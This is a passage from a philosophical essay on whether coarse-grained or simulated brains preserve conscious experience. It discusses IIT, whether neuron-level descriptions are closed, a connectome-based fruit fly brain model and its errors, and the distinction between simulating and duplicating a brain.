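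Kleiner and Hoel (2021) generalize the problem in *Falsification and consciousness*. A test compares the experience that a theory predicts from a system's inner workings with the experience that researchers infer from its reports or behavior. If the two are independent, the prediction can change while the inference stays the same, and any minimally informative theory is already falsified. If they are strictly dependent, no result could falsify the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think the usual reliance on reports and behavior implies independence, so the difficulty extends to many other theories.

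IIT's defenders deny that two systems that function alike must have the same experience. *What we are is more than what we do* calls consciousness a matter of "being" rather than "doing", and concludes that functional criteria aren't enough to identify it. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues propose testing the theory mainly in healthy adults, where consciousness is certain, and then extrapolating to machines. They cite an index, calculated from the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, that reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anesthesia and in disorders of consciousness. They also suggest that evolutionary pressure might explain why function and experience go together in humans.

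This seems a good answer to the charge that IIT is already false. Nobody has observed that the two tollbooth circuits have the same experience, so the theory hasn't made a prediction that turned out wrong. But the evidence from humans doesn't show that IIT is right about computers. A functionalist can accept that the index tracks consciousness in brains and attribute this to the organization it measures. Functionalists can't settle the question by experiment either, because a simulated person would report the same experiences whether or not she had any.

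Hanson and Walker's remedy is to require that a theory's verdicts stay the same under any change that leaves the inference about experience fixed. This would strongly support the view that coarse-graining preserves consciousness. If we infer experience from behavior alone, the remedy leads back to behaviorism, and if we infer it from the automaton described without its components, the division into parts can't matter. Their earlier paper, *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, assumes something similar when it defines behavior by the pattern of transitions between states, however those states are labeled. For IIT, though, a string of bits isn't an arbitrary label, because each bit is the state of a physical part. The remedy also seems to let the evidence we happen to use determine what experience depends on, which a realist about experience has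 no reason to accept.

### Macrostates of the whole system

In *Dynamical Emergence Theory* (2020), Roy Moyal, Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman also look for the relevant grain in a system's own dynamics. They define the amount and structure of experience by the topology and geometry of the system's collective activity. They propose that distinct perceptual states correspond to macrostates, which come from optimally dividing up all the system's possible states.

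On this proposal, two slightly different firing patterns in the same macrostate correspond to the same perceptual state, so a description of the brain could merge them without losing anything that matters to perception. This gives coarse-graining a more direct role than in IIT, where one first identifies the units and then examines how they affect one another.

But the best way to divide up a brain's states isn't necessarily the best way to divide up the states of a computer that simulates it. The computer's states also include those of its program, buffers and clock. The simulated neurons might pass through all the right macrostates while the best division of the computer's states followed something else, such as the stage of its processing cycle. A macrostate theory could then deny that the simulation has the brain's experience, even though the theory has no rule like exclusion and doesn't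 require feedback between the parts.

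## A cortical neuron and what its spikes leave out

Talk of a neuron-level automaton assumes that brains implement one. A brain does so only if the description in terms of neurons is closed, meaning that a neuron's next spike doesn't depend on anything the description has merged or left out. Otherwise, a chip or a citizen has no reliable rule to follow at that level.

### Spikes, voltages and chemistry

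A spike is a brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its axon to other neurons. The sparsest neural-level description of a brain lists only which neurons are spiking in each millisecond. It leaves out the states of ion channels and the voltages they control in the dendrites, the branching fibers where most inputs arrive. It also leaves out chemical messengers that bypass the synapses, such as nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses out of one neuron and through the membranes of its neighbors. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are missing too, although they take up and release substances that affect firing. So are changes in gene expression, which alter how many channels and receptors a neuron has over hours or days.

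A list of current spikes isn't closed even for very simple neurons. In the integrate-and-fire model, each neuron has a single voltage that inputs push up or down, and it spikes when the voltage reaches a threshold. Two silent neurons can differ in voltage, and the same input may then trigger a spike in one but not the other. Including the voltage fixes this. Let V be the voltage relative to rest, and suppose it decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the neuron hasn't spiked, its voltage one millisecond later is

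V(t + 1) = e^(−1/20) × V(t) + new input ≈ 0.95 × V(t) + new input.

The present voltage and the next input determine what happens next, however the voltage came about.

A component of a CSA can have as many values as we like, so a neuron-level automaton can include one or more voltages for each neuron. Dendrites may be no harder to include in principle. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a model of only the cell body of a hippocampal neuron, which could not reproduce the behavior of a detailed simulation with dendrites. When the model also learned a current to replace the dendrites, it matched the simulation closely. Influences that bypass the synapses are harder to include, because they require new components or new connections between the existing ones.

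### Imitating one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial neural networks to imitate single neurons to study how complicated one neuron's rule is. They began with a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted this neuron's spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input. This fits the equation above, in which the effect of an input that moves the voltage by 5 millivolts has fallen below 0.1 millivolts 80 milliseconds later.

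They then fitted networks to a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. A good fit now required seven layers of 128 units each. Given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, this network assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike about 99.1 percent of the time. The 2021 journal version gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

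When the researchers removed the model's NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer did just as well. The current through these receptors lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, and therefore on the activity of neighboring synapses. The receptors make the neuron sensitive to combinations of inputs and to their timing. The layer counts are upper bounds, because training might have missed a smaller network that would suffice. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers already give close to the best fit.

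More recent work compares species. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in the data release *FCI neuron TCNs*, train a three-layer network of fixed size on each neuron model and score how badly it does. If A is the accuracy measure that was 99.1 percent for the rat cell, their index is

log₁₀(1000 × (1 − A)) / 2,

which is 0 when A is 0.999 and 1 when A is 0.9. Twelve models of rat neurons scored between 0.19 and 0.25, and twelve models of human neurons scored between 0.31 and 0.43. The scale magnifies small differences, since A was about 0.993 even for the hardest human neuron. In their review of human neuron models, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, also describe dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. No neuron that simply added up its inputs and compared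 the total with a threshold could do this.

### A complicated rule is still a rule

Complexity alone doesn't rule out neurons as the units of the brain-level automaton, because closure concerns what a neuron's output depends on, and a very complicated rule can still depend on nothing outside the description. The networks that Beniaguev and colleagues trained received only the spikes arriving at the synapses, and they could predict the neuron's output because those recent inputs almost completely determine it. The networks' depth is a sign of how complicated the neuron-level rule is. If anything, their success is evidence that the simulated neuron is closed.

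But the simulated cell had no glia around it, no nitric oxide and no changes in gene expression, so the experiment couldn't have revealed their influence. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the gap between such models and real cells. The researchers' networks imitated detailed models of three types of human inhibitory neuron with a voltage error of 2 to 3 percent. The detailed models differed from recordings of the real cells by 13 to 24 percent in voltage and by 35 to 50 percent in the number of spikes. The researchers advise caution because they had only one or two recordings per cell. Some of the gap may also come from poorly fitted models rather than missing mechanisms.

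Real neurons can also respond differently to the same input. Near the firing threshold, one input can have several distinct outcomes, and according to *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026), a network trained to predict a single response then tends to predict an average that matches none of them. The variation might be noise, or it might reflect a hidden state that a better description would include. It is hard to tell which from records of the input and the voltage.

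Recordings from living brains suggest that simple rules explain much of neurons' activity. Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested how well a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, without interactions between inputs, accounts for each neuron's activity. This sum explained about 90 percent of the variability in the hippocampus and visual cortex of mice, and 62 percent in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In the mice, the remaining tenth or so includes the effects of interactions, delays and hidden influences combined.

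This doesn't have to conflict with the results about deep networks, since a neuron capable of complicated responses may seldom receive inputs that produce them. But it doesn't test closure, because Lynn's model predicts a neuron's activity from what other neurons are doing in the same brief window, and one neuron can predict another well without affecting it. Implementing an automaton also requires the right transitions from states that never occur in normal life, and correlations in ordinary activity can't establish those.

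### Matching everything a neuron does

The philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have used biochemical detail to question whether silicon could replace neurons. Spikes are only part of a neuron's full functional profile, which includes everything that affects the neuron and everything it affects. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Is the mind a program?* (EuanMcLean, 2024), Cao discusses ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The calcium waves that travel between glial cells and influence neurons need ATP to spread. ATP also breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes mammals sleepy. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which in less than a second can change how a neuron responds to later stimuli.

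A chip with the same profile would have to use ATP, release adenosine and respond to both. The more such requirements we add, the more the chip has to resemble a living cell. Block had a related doubt about the little men who each simulate one neuron.

A functionalist can reply that Chalmers's chips come with transducers and that engineers could add more for chemicals. Two neighboring chips wouldn't need real adenosine between them if their signals kept track of how much there would have been. This preserves how the parts depend on one another, which is all functionalists require. But the chips would then implement an automaton that includes some chemistry. The biochemical argument therefore reduces the number of systems to which organizational invariance applies, without refuting the principle. A system that copied only the spikes would not be covered, because it would not share the brain's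 fine-grained organization.

### Whether a brain has software

*Is the mind a program?* goes further and argues that brains have no software layer separate from their hardware. Such a layer would have to be closed, be simple enough for a computer on Earth to run at the brain's own speed, and fix every detail of the person's experience. EuanMcLean thinks a description in terms of spikes is simple enough but not closed. We could add ATP, but its movement depends on temperature, electromagnetic fields and much else, so we would have to keep adding detail until the description was too complicated to run.

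He also thinks that there was no evolutionary pressure to separate the two layers. Engineers separate them so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain only ever runs one mind. Keeping the layers separate uses energy, and he says that neuromorphic hardware, which separates them less strictly, can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. New functions also evolve from whatever processes are available, much as a hurried programmer patches code in many places instead of writing a new module.

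There may be an evolutionary reason in the other direction. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, point out that organisms have to control themselves and their surroundings without using too much energy. Large-scale quantities are much easier to control than small-scale ones. For example, it is easy to warm a glass of water but almost impossible to steer one of its molecules. Selection might therefore favor organisms whose large-scale states follow their own rules. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't infer from either how close to closed an actual brain is.

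Commenters on the post dispute its evidence from neuroscience. Rafael Harth suggests that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error. He thinks the argument needs a mechanism with a major computational role. EuanMcLean replies that any one mechanism is unlikely to matter, but that there are so many that at least one probably does.

Seth Herd, who mentions a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, still largely accepts the neuron doctrine, on which the mind depends on the signals neurons send one another. He thinks neurons carry enough information, and that it changes fast enough, to account for conscious experience, while other mechanisms mostly support and regulate this signaling. He argues that if consciousness required all the complex chemical interactions, we would lose it whenever we entered a magnetic field or our electrolytes were out of balance.

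Herd's argument works for mild electrolyte imbalances, which alter many molecular details and leave people awake, though severe ones can cause a coma. It supports the claim that consciousness doesn't depend on those details. It doesn't show that they have no effect on what the experience is like, and Herd doesn't say that it does. He expects a rough simulation of a brain to have something very much like an average human experience, but not a precise copy of a particular person's.

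### Noise and slow chemistry

Chalmers ignored very fine detail because he thought noise would drown it out. Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in the comments. If his building manager set the basement thermostat to 20.1 °C instead of 20 °C, Byrnes's brain would be very slightly warmer, a few synapses would behave differently, and he would eventually have different thoughts. But he would still have the same kind of conscious experience. Likewise, a simulation of his brain doesn't have to follow the same train of thought that his brain would have followed.

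This reply works for small influences that, like noise, have no systematic connection with what the neurons are doing. Adenosine, by contrast, builds up while a person is awake, affects many neurons together and makes the person sleepy, so averaging won't remove it and a closed description has to include it. But one slowly changing number for each brain region might be enough, which would make the description only slightly more complicated. Gene expression may be even easier to handle, since we can treat it as fixed for the few seconds that an experience lasts.

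A chemical influence that was fast and local as well as systematic would be a bigger problem for the neuron doctrine, because neither averages nor a few extra numbers would capture it. Nitric oxide and cyclic AMP are possible examples. But evidence that a chemical affects firing doesn't by itself show that we need to track it molecule by molecule.

### A formal test

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objects that exact closure is impossible for nearly any interesting system. His own laptop has a wiring fault that affects its behavior, and no abstract model of a laptop would include it. EuanMcLean agrees that closure comes in degrees. Rosas and colleagues offer a way to make this precise. Let X be a detailed record of a system over time, and let Z be a coarse record that we compute from X. Then Z is informationally closed if

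I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The equation holds when the extra detail in X would not help anyone predict Z.

Rosas and colleagues also define computational closure, using a process's ε-machine, the simplest automaton that predicts the process as well as possible. Each state of the ε-machine groups together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the process's future. Z is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of X. They prove that, when each entry in Z depends only on the corresponding entry in X, informational closure implies computational closure but not the other way round. They also prove that informational closure is equivalent to a form of causal closure, in which every distinction in X that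 affects Z's future is available from Z itself.

The six-state counter shows how this differs from the simpler test of whether the current merged state determines the next. Suppose the counter receives an input of 1 at every step, and we merge neighbors into the blocks A = {0, 1}, B = {2, 3} and C = {4, 5}. The record is then A, A, B, B, C, C, repeating. As before, this merging is not a coarse-graining. But someone who remembers the earlier blocks can predict the later ones perfectly, so the record is informationally closed. Its ε-machine has six states, as many as the counter, so the merging hasn't simplified the computation. If we record remainders on division by 3 instead, the ε-machine has three states.

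Something similar could be true of spikes. A long record of them might predict future spikes nearly as well as a record that included the voltages in the dendrites, because earlier spikes largely produced those voltages. The record of spikes would then be close to informationally closed. But an automaton making these predictions would have to store most of the distinctions that the record seemed to leave out.

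Noise can also make a description fail the test. Suppose a neuron is so close to its threshold that the record of spikes gives even odds of firing, and the present state of some molecule determines whether it fires. The detailed record then contains one more bit about the next step than the coarse record does, so informational closure fails. Chalmers's point about noise gives a reason to think that the missing bits don't matter to the mind, but it doesn't make the neural level closed by this standard. The difference between the two sides of the equation would measure how far a description of the brain is from closure, but not whether the missing bits matter to experience.

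Rosas and colleagues demonstrate their framework on models, including neural networks that store and retrieve memories. They warn that the framework supports conclusions about the effects of intervening on a system only if the detailed record covers the whole system. No recording of a human brain comes close to covering the whole brain.

### If the neural level isn't closed

If the neural level isn't closed, the refinement-only view requires other systems to match an automaton that brains don't implement. Its defenders can move down to a closed level, which may mean including a good deal of chemistry. Refinements of this finer automaton would still preserve experience, but a computer that simulated only the neurons would no longer qualify. Alternatively, they can accept an approximate match at the neural level, but they would then have to explain why approximation is acceptable and coarse-graining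 isn't, since both discard detail.

For the coarse-graining view, this would rule out one image but not every coarser one. Suppose we merge states 1, 3 and 5 of the six-state counter and keep 0, 2 and 4 separate. The result isn't closed, because an input of 1 can lead from the merged state to any of the other three. But if we also merge 0, 2 and 4 into a second state, we are left with odd and even, and that description is closed. A brain might similarly have a closed description in terms of the collective activity of large groups of neurons, even if individual spikes depend on chemistry. EuanMcLean starts from spikes and considers adding detail, so his search could miss such a description. The description would also have to keep apart all the states in which the person's experience differs, and nobody knows whether any description coarser than spikes is closed and keeps those states apart.

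The single-grain view is less vulnerable because the grain that IIT selects needn't be exactly closed. A failure of closure wouldn't by itself show that the neural level was the wrong one.

The consequences are also less serious for whether a system is conscious at all. One commenter, JBlack, objects that the difficulty of perfectly copying a particular brain doesn't rule out a conscious emulation of one. EuanMcLean replies that he is only arguing against the claim that a practical simulation would have the same experience as the brain. A simulation that left out adenosine might never feel tired in the way its original did, but it could still be conscious.

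## A fly brain simulated with simplified neurons

Nobody can yet check how close a neuron-level description of a human brain comes to being closed. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is easier to study because researchers have a connectome, or wiring map, of its whole brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the connectome to build a working model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and compared its behavior with that of living flies. We can learn from this how a simplified model relates to a real brain without assuming that flies are conscious.

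### The rule for each neuron

Every neuron in the model follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Let V be its voltage in millivolts above the resting level, and let *g* be the remaining effect of recent input. With time in milliseconds,

dV/dt = (g − V)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

So V moves toward *g* while *g* fades. When V reaches 7, the neuron spikes, V and *g* return to 0, and the neuron does not respond to its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach other neurons. For each synapse, it raises the receiving neuron's *g* by 0.275 if the sender is excitatory and lowers *g* by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory.

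Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses, so that its *g* jumps to 27.5. In the next tenth of a millisecond, V rises by 0.1 × 27.5/20, or about 0.14, and *g* falls by 0.1 × 27.5/5 = 0.55, to 26.95. If we keep repeating this step, V peaks at about 4.3 after about 9 milliseconds and then falls, so the neuron doesn't spike. The peak is proportional to the number of synapses, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

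Three numbers describe the state of each neuron: V, *g* and the time since its last spike. The third is enough to track both the pause after a spike and the delay before the spike arrives, because the delay is shorter than the pause and a neuron therefore never has two spikes on the way at once. Together with the stimulation, these numbers determine what the model does next, so the model is a combinatorial-state automaton with one component per neuron.

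Shiu and colleagues took all but one of the parameters from earlier measurements and models. They set the remaining one, the strength per synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes per second made a certain motor neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

### How the predictions fared

The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis when a hungry fly tastes sugar. In the model, strong sugar input activated MN9 in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the same input activated it in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the model's response depends on the actual wiring.

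In one experiment, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also made the proboscis extend. The model was right about 101 types, but someone who predicted no effect every time would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that could be tested, the model was right 91 percent of the time. Excluding this experiment, it was right 84 percent of the time, which is probably the fairer measure.

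Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress the response to weak sugar but not fully suppress the response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. Tests like these put the brain into states it might not enter by itself, which matters for judging what the brain implements.

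Others have since extended the approach. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) applies the same kind of model to vision. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues kept the published parameters but used a connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord. They tested 15 pathways with known roles in behavior, and seven passed.

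The researchers also connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odor sources in a set of arenas, compared with 18 percent when they rewired the network but kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections. However, a hand-written rule steered the body, and the network supplied only one number to that rule, representing how attractive the odor was. When the researchers removed the roughly 4,600 neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's center for odor learning, the simulated fly no longer reached any source in a test arena. When they then fixed the number at 1.44, it reached every source again. Successful behavior in such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model matches what happens inside the brain.

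### From the fly to the computer

Let M be the fly's neural-level automaton, including whatever chemistry it needs to be closed, and let S be the simplified model. The fly and the computer are then related as follows.

fly → M ⇢ S ← computer

The solid arrows stand for implementation, and the dashed arrow for a coarse-graining that may or may not exist. The computer implements S (strictly, a version with rounded numbers and short time steps) because it stores each neuron's state separately and updates it by the model's rule. The type of computer doesn't matter for this. Shiu and colleagues used ordinary processors, which took about five minutes to simulate one second. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation on a neuromorphic chip.

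If S is an image of M, the fly implements S too, by the proof given at the start. If S isn't an image of M, the computer may be running an automaton that the fly doesn't implement.

A model can fail to be an image in two ways. It may fail closure by leaving out a state that affects what happens next, so that no rule stated in its own variables could be right. Or it may satisfy closure, with the right variables but the wrong rule, which someone could correct without adding any variables.

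### Testing the omissions one at a time

Some neurons pass current to one another through channels called gap junctions, which don't show up in the images used to build the connectome. The giant fiber, which triggers the fly's escape jump, is connected this way to a motor neuron for take-off. The connectome records only 13 chemical synapses between them, and in the model of Minnick and colleagues the motor neuron did not fire. Once they added the equivalent of 208 synapses on each side, it fired once for every giant fiber spike. The current through a gap junction depends on the voltages of the two neurons, which the model already tracks, so the problem seems to be a wrong rule rather than a missing state.

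The model also assumes that neurons are silent until something stimulates them. In living flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but the model doesn't predict this. Phantom inhibits another type, Scapula, which inhibits a third type that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom makes the proboscis extend by stopping Scapula from inhibiting the third type. But in the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing.

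The same problem affects steering. A neuron called DNa02 turns a walking fly partly by shortening the strides on its own side, and a silent network has no leg activity to reduce. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input at 2 Hz, DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side, but by slightly less than the threshold they had set in advance. The same input weakened the response to sugar enough that it failed its test. Uniform noise is evidently a poor substitute for the fly's own ongoing activity. If this activity comes from neurons already in the model, a better rule could produce it, but if it depends on hormones or signals from the body, the model needs more variables.

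Chemical signals are a clearer example of a state that the model leaves out. The model predicts that silencing a type of neuron called Usnea won't affect feeding, but in living flies it does. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that these neurons need to process neuropeptides, which are signaling molecules, the effect was similar to silencing the neurons. Hunger also alters the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to. An experimenter can account for the change in the sugar-sensing neurons by adjusting the model's input, but the change in the neurons they connect to occurs inside the network. A hungry fly and a fed one could therefore have the same voltages, remaining inputs and spike times but respond differently to the same taste.

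When a fly smells an odor during punishment, dopamine weakens the synapses from the Kenyon cells, which encode the odor, to the output neurons that carry the fly's response. Shiu and colleagues kept all synapses fixed, so their model could not learn this way. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) made 18,674 of these connections adjustable and stimulated 12 dopamine neurons as a substitute for punishment. After 30 pairings of an odor with this stimulation, the response of the output neurons that promote approach had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz, while the responses to other odors changed little.

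At rest, this network has the same voltages before and after training, but it responds differently to the next odor. The state must therefore include the strengths of the synapses. Asis wrote the learning rule by hand, so the simulation is not evidence that flies learn in exactly this way. But the weakening has been measured in living flies, and that is enough to show that a model with fixed synapses isn't closed.

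The simulation makes a more basic error with smell. In Minnick and colleagues' network, each of the two test odors activated 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. The model treats certain local neurons as strongly excitatory at their chemical synapses, whereas in the fly much of their excitation passes through electrical synapses. Even faint input can therefore start activity that continues after the input stops. Minnick and colleagues restored a realistic response by reducing these chemical synapses to 15 percent of their strength. Asis had the same problem and instead reversed the sign of 44 local neurons, then multiplied the strength of another class of connections by eight.

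Coarse-graining can merge the states of the fly's brain but can't add new ones. As far as we know, the fly's brain has no state in which most of its Kenyon cells keep firing without an odor. If so, a model with such a state isn't a coarse-graining of the fly's brain, however much detail we ignore.

Other assumptions probably cause further errors. The model treats each neuron as a single point, without dendrites. It also treats each neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory, based on its predicted transmitter. In Minnick and colleagues' network, a neuron called APL excites the Kenyon cells, but in the fly it inhibits them.

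### Errors in states that never occur

Errors in rare states might not matter to experience. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a simulated brain with five cortical neurons that all fire in response to green light. The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage, then attached a device that injects current whenever a neuron departs from its recording. When they showed the green light again, every neuron matched its recording, so the device did nothing. But with the device attached, the network could no longer respond differently to red light.

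The paper treats this as a problem for functionalism, because the computation has changed without changing the activity. A functionalist can reply that the device changes what each neuron would do in other circumstances, even if the device stays idle. This reply is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe that an idle device could end an experience. Anyone who doubts it should also worry less about a model's errors in states that the model never enters. But hunger, learning and ongoing activity are part of a fly's ordinary life, so that doubt wouldn't excuse the errors they cause.

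### What the model and the fly still share

A model can be wrong about a system and still share an image with it. Suppose someone models the six-state counter with a machine that adds 3 at each input of 1 instead of adding 1. From 0, the counter moves to 1 and the machine to 3. The machine gets every such transition wrong, but both systems switch between odd and even each time. The two-state parity automaton is therefore an image of both, and the machine would perfectly predict a lamp that lit up at odd counts.

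This suggests a test for brain models that doesn't require S to be an image of M. We can look for an automaton that is an image of both and ask which differences it preserves. If it distinguishes all the states in which a brain's experience differs, the coarse-graining view can still apply. If it records only which stimuli make the proboscis move, hardly anyone will think that is enough to preserve consciousness.

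The image shared by the fly and the model seems to be quite coarse. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate and prefer to interpret broad differences, such as whether adding a bitter taste lowers the activity of MN9. Many of their correct predictions are of this kind. They also tested neurons inside the feeding and grooming circuits, so the model and the fly share more than the relation between taste and movement. But some predictions fail, so even this coarse image is only approximate.

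An exact image that matches at one step will also match at the next, but small errors in an approximate image can grow. If a neuron's V reaches 7.0 in the fly and only 6.9 in the model, the fly's neuron spikes and the model's doesn't, and this difference spreads to every neuron downstream. So a model that works well for the one-second simulations that Shiu and colleagues ran might be much worse over a minute.

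### A scale of brain models

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) lists eleven levels at which one could try to copy a brain. The table groups them and gives familiar examples where they exist.

| Levels | What the model describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level processing of information | A program with modules for memory and planning |
| 2–3 | Brain regions or populations of neurons | Models of a region's average activity |
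| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | The fly model |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages in the compartments of each neuron | Detailed models of cortical neurons |
| 6–9 | Metabolites, proteins and their arrangement in the cell | |
| 10–11 | Single molecules and quantum interactions | |

The fly model is a simple example of level 4 because all its neurons have the same properties and its synapses never change. A level 5 model also includes the spikes tracked at level 4, so we can easily map its states onto level 4 states by ignoring the additional detail. This doesn't make level 4 closed, because the scale ranks models by how much they include. We still have to test whether what they leave out affects the rest.

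In their review *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), including Shiu, say that it is still unclear which biological details are necessary to emulate a brain. They follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention.

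By this definition, a model could emulate a brain at level 4 and fail to emulate it at level 5. Zanichelli and colleagues don't discuss which level would preserve consciousness, and it may not be the best level for science. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers can now simulate the spiking neurons of an entire hemisphere, but such models are harder to fit to an individual and to interpret than models of average activity. These are good reasons for a scientist to prefer a coarse model, but they have no obvious bearing on what the model would experience.

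### Perfect and practical simulations

In the post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, EuanMcLean distinguishes two claims about simulated brains. Theoretical computational functionalism is the claim that a simulation with perfect physics down to the atoms would have the same experience as the original brain. Practical computational functionalism is the claim that a simulation at some coarser level would be enough, provided it can run at the brain's speed on a computer that fits on Earth.

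The practical claim adds limits on size and speed to the coarse-graining view. The fly model illustrates the kind of simulation this claim covers, but on a single ordinary processor thread it runs about 300 times too slowly to meet the speed requirement. Hardware may not be the main obstacle, since Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations with simplified neurons that approach the scale of a human brain.

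If the practical claim is true because implementing some coarse image is sufficient for the experience, then the theoretical claim is also true, because the perfect simulation would implement that image too. But the theoretical claim doesn't imply the practical one, since the experience might depend on detail that only the perfect simulation includes.

EuanMcLean rejects both claims. He argues against the practical one in *Is the mind a program?*, on the grounds that brains probably have no software layer. The fly simulation supports him to some extent, since several of its omissions mattered. But these were omissions from one very simple model, and many seem fixable by adding connections or a limited number of variables. The practical claim is true if any coarse level works, so the failure of this one doesn't refute it.

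He argues against the theoretical claim on the grounds that computation depends on how we choose to describe a system, whereas consciousness is an objective property. Functionalists can reply, following Chalmers, that there is an objective fact about which automata a system implements. But this leaves open which of those automata the system's experience depends on.

Here too he argues mainly against sameness of experience. He also warns that computers could be conscious even if computational functionalism is false. Yet he later writes that, in that case, coarse simulations of our brains "will not be conscious". By his own reasoning, he should say only that they might not be.

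### Simulations and duplicates

Critics of functionalism often say that a computer would merely simulate a brain, and that consciousness requires a duplicate. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, tries to make this distinction precise. On his account, a scientific model consists of a mathematical structure, an interpretation that assigns measurable properties to its variables, and another that assigns causal processes to its rules. A system simulates a target relative to a model if its states map onto the model's mathematical states. It duplicates the target only if it also has those properties and processes.

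His main example is a model of a forest fire, a grid in which burning trees ignite their neighbors. A computer that runs the model simulates a fire, but nothing in it burns. Students who light and remove candles on a board according to the model's rules come closer to duplicating a fire, because the candles burn, but the students spread the fire themselves, whereas heat spreads it in a forest. If they instead arrange matches so that each one ignites the next, they have a duplicate.

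What counts as a duplicate therefore depends on the model. A mechanical heart duplicates a human heart relative to a model of blood flow, while a heart printed from human tissue duplicates it relative to a model of anatomy, even if it can't pump. Duplication, like implementation, survives refinement. Adding detail that the model leaves out doesn't stop something from being a duplicate, as long as the model still describes it.

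Brinz applies the account to a model of the mammalian brain with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. To duplicate a brain relative to this model, a system would need real electrical potentials, ion transport and synapses that respond to dopamine. He relaxes these conditions for models of computation, where any measurable property can stand for a variable. But the property must vary in proportion to the variable, and connected parts must interact directly.

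A digital computer fails even the relaxed conditions. When V doubles in the fly model, the computer stores a different pattern of charges, but none of its voltages double. Loihi 2 is also digital, so using a neuromorphic chip isn't enough. Brinz thinks analog chips could duplicate small neural networks if they represent activity with continuous voltages and synapses with adjustable resistances.

The requirement of proportion is stricter than Chalmers's definition, which requires only that a component's states change according to the rule. Brinz derives it from the idea that measurements of a duplicate should agree with the model's predictions. This is a reasonable condition for a model to describe something correctly, but using it as a condition for consciousness requires a further argument.

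The account also allows for error, because no real system fits a model exactly. A duplicate's measurements have to fall within a margin that suits the model's purpose. A margin suitable for predicting feeding may be much too wide for preserving an experience. Two systems that each match a model exactly also match each other, but this doesn't hold for approximate matches, since two voltages that are each within 1 millivolt of the model's value can be 2 millivolts apart.

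### A human brain modeled in the same way

Suppose researchers had a complete human connectome and built a model from it by the same method, with fixed synapses and neurons that are silent at rest. On the refinement-only view, the model wouldn't have the original person's experience. It would implement neither her brain-level automaton nor a refinement of it, because it would leave out states that her next state depends on.

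The coarse-graining view doesn't help this model much. If the network starts at rest and receives no input, it stays at rest. But a person lying awake in a dark, quiet room can plan a journey or remember a song, and these are different experiences. The model has only one resting state for all of them, so it breaks the rule that a coarse-grained image must keep states with different experiences distinct. Self-sustaining activity like that in the fly's smell circuit wouldn't solve this unless it varied with the person's thoughts.

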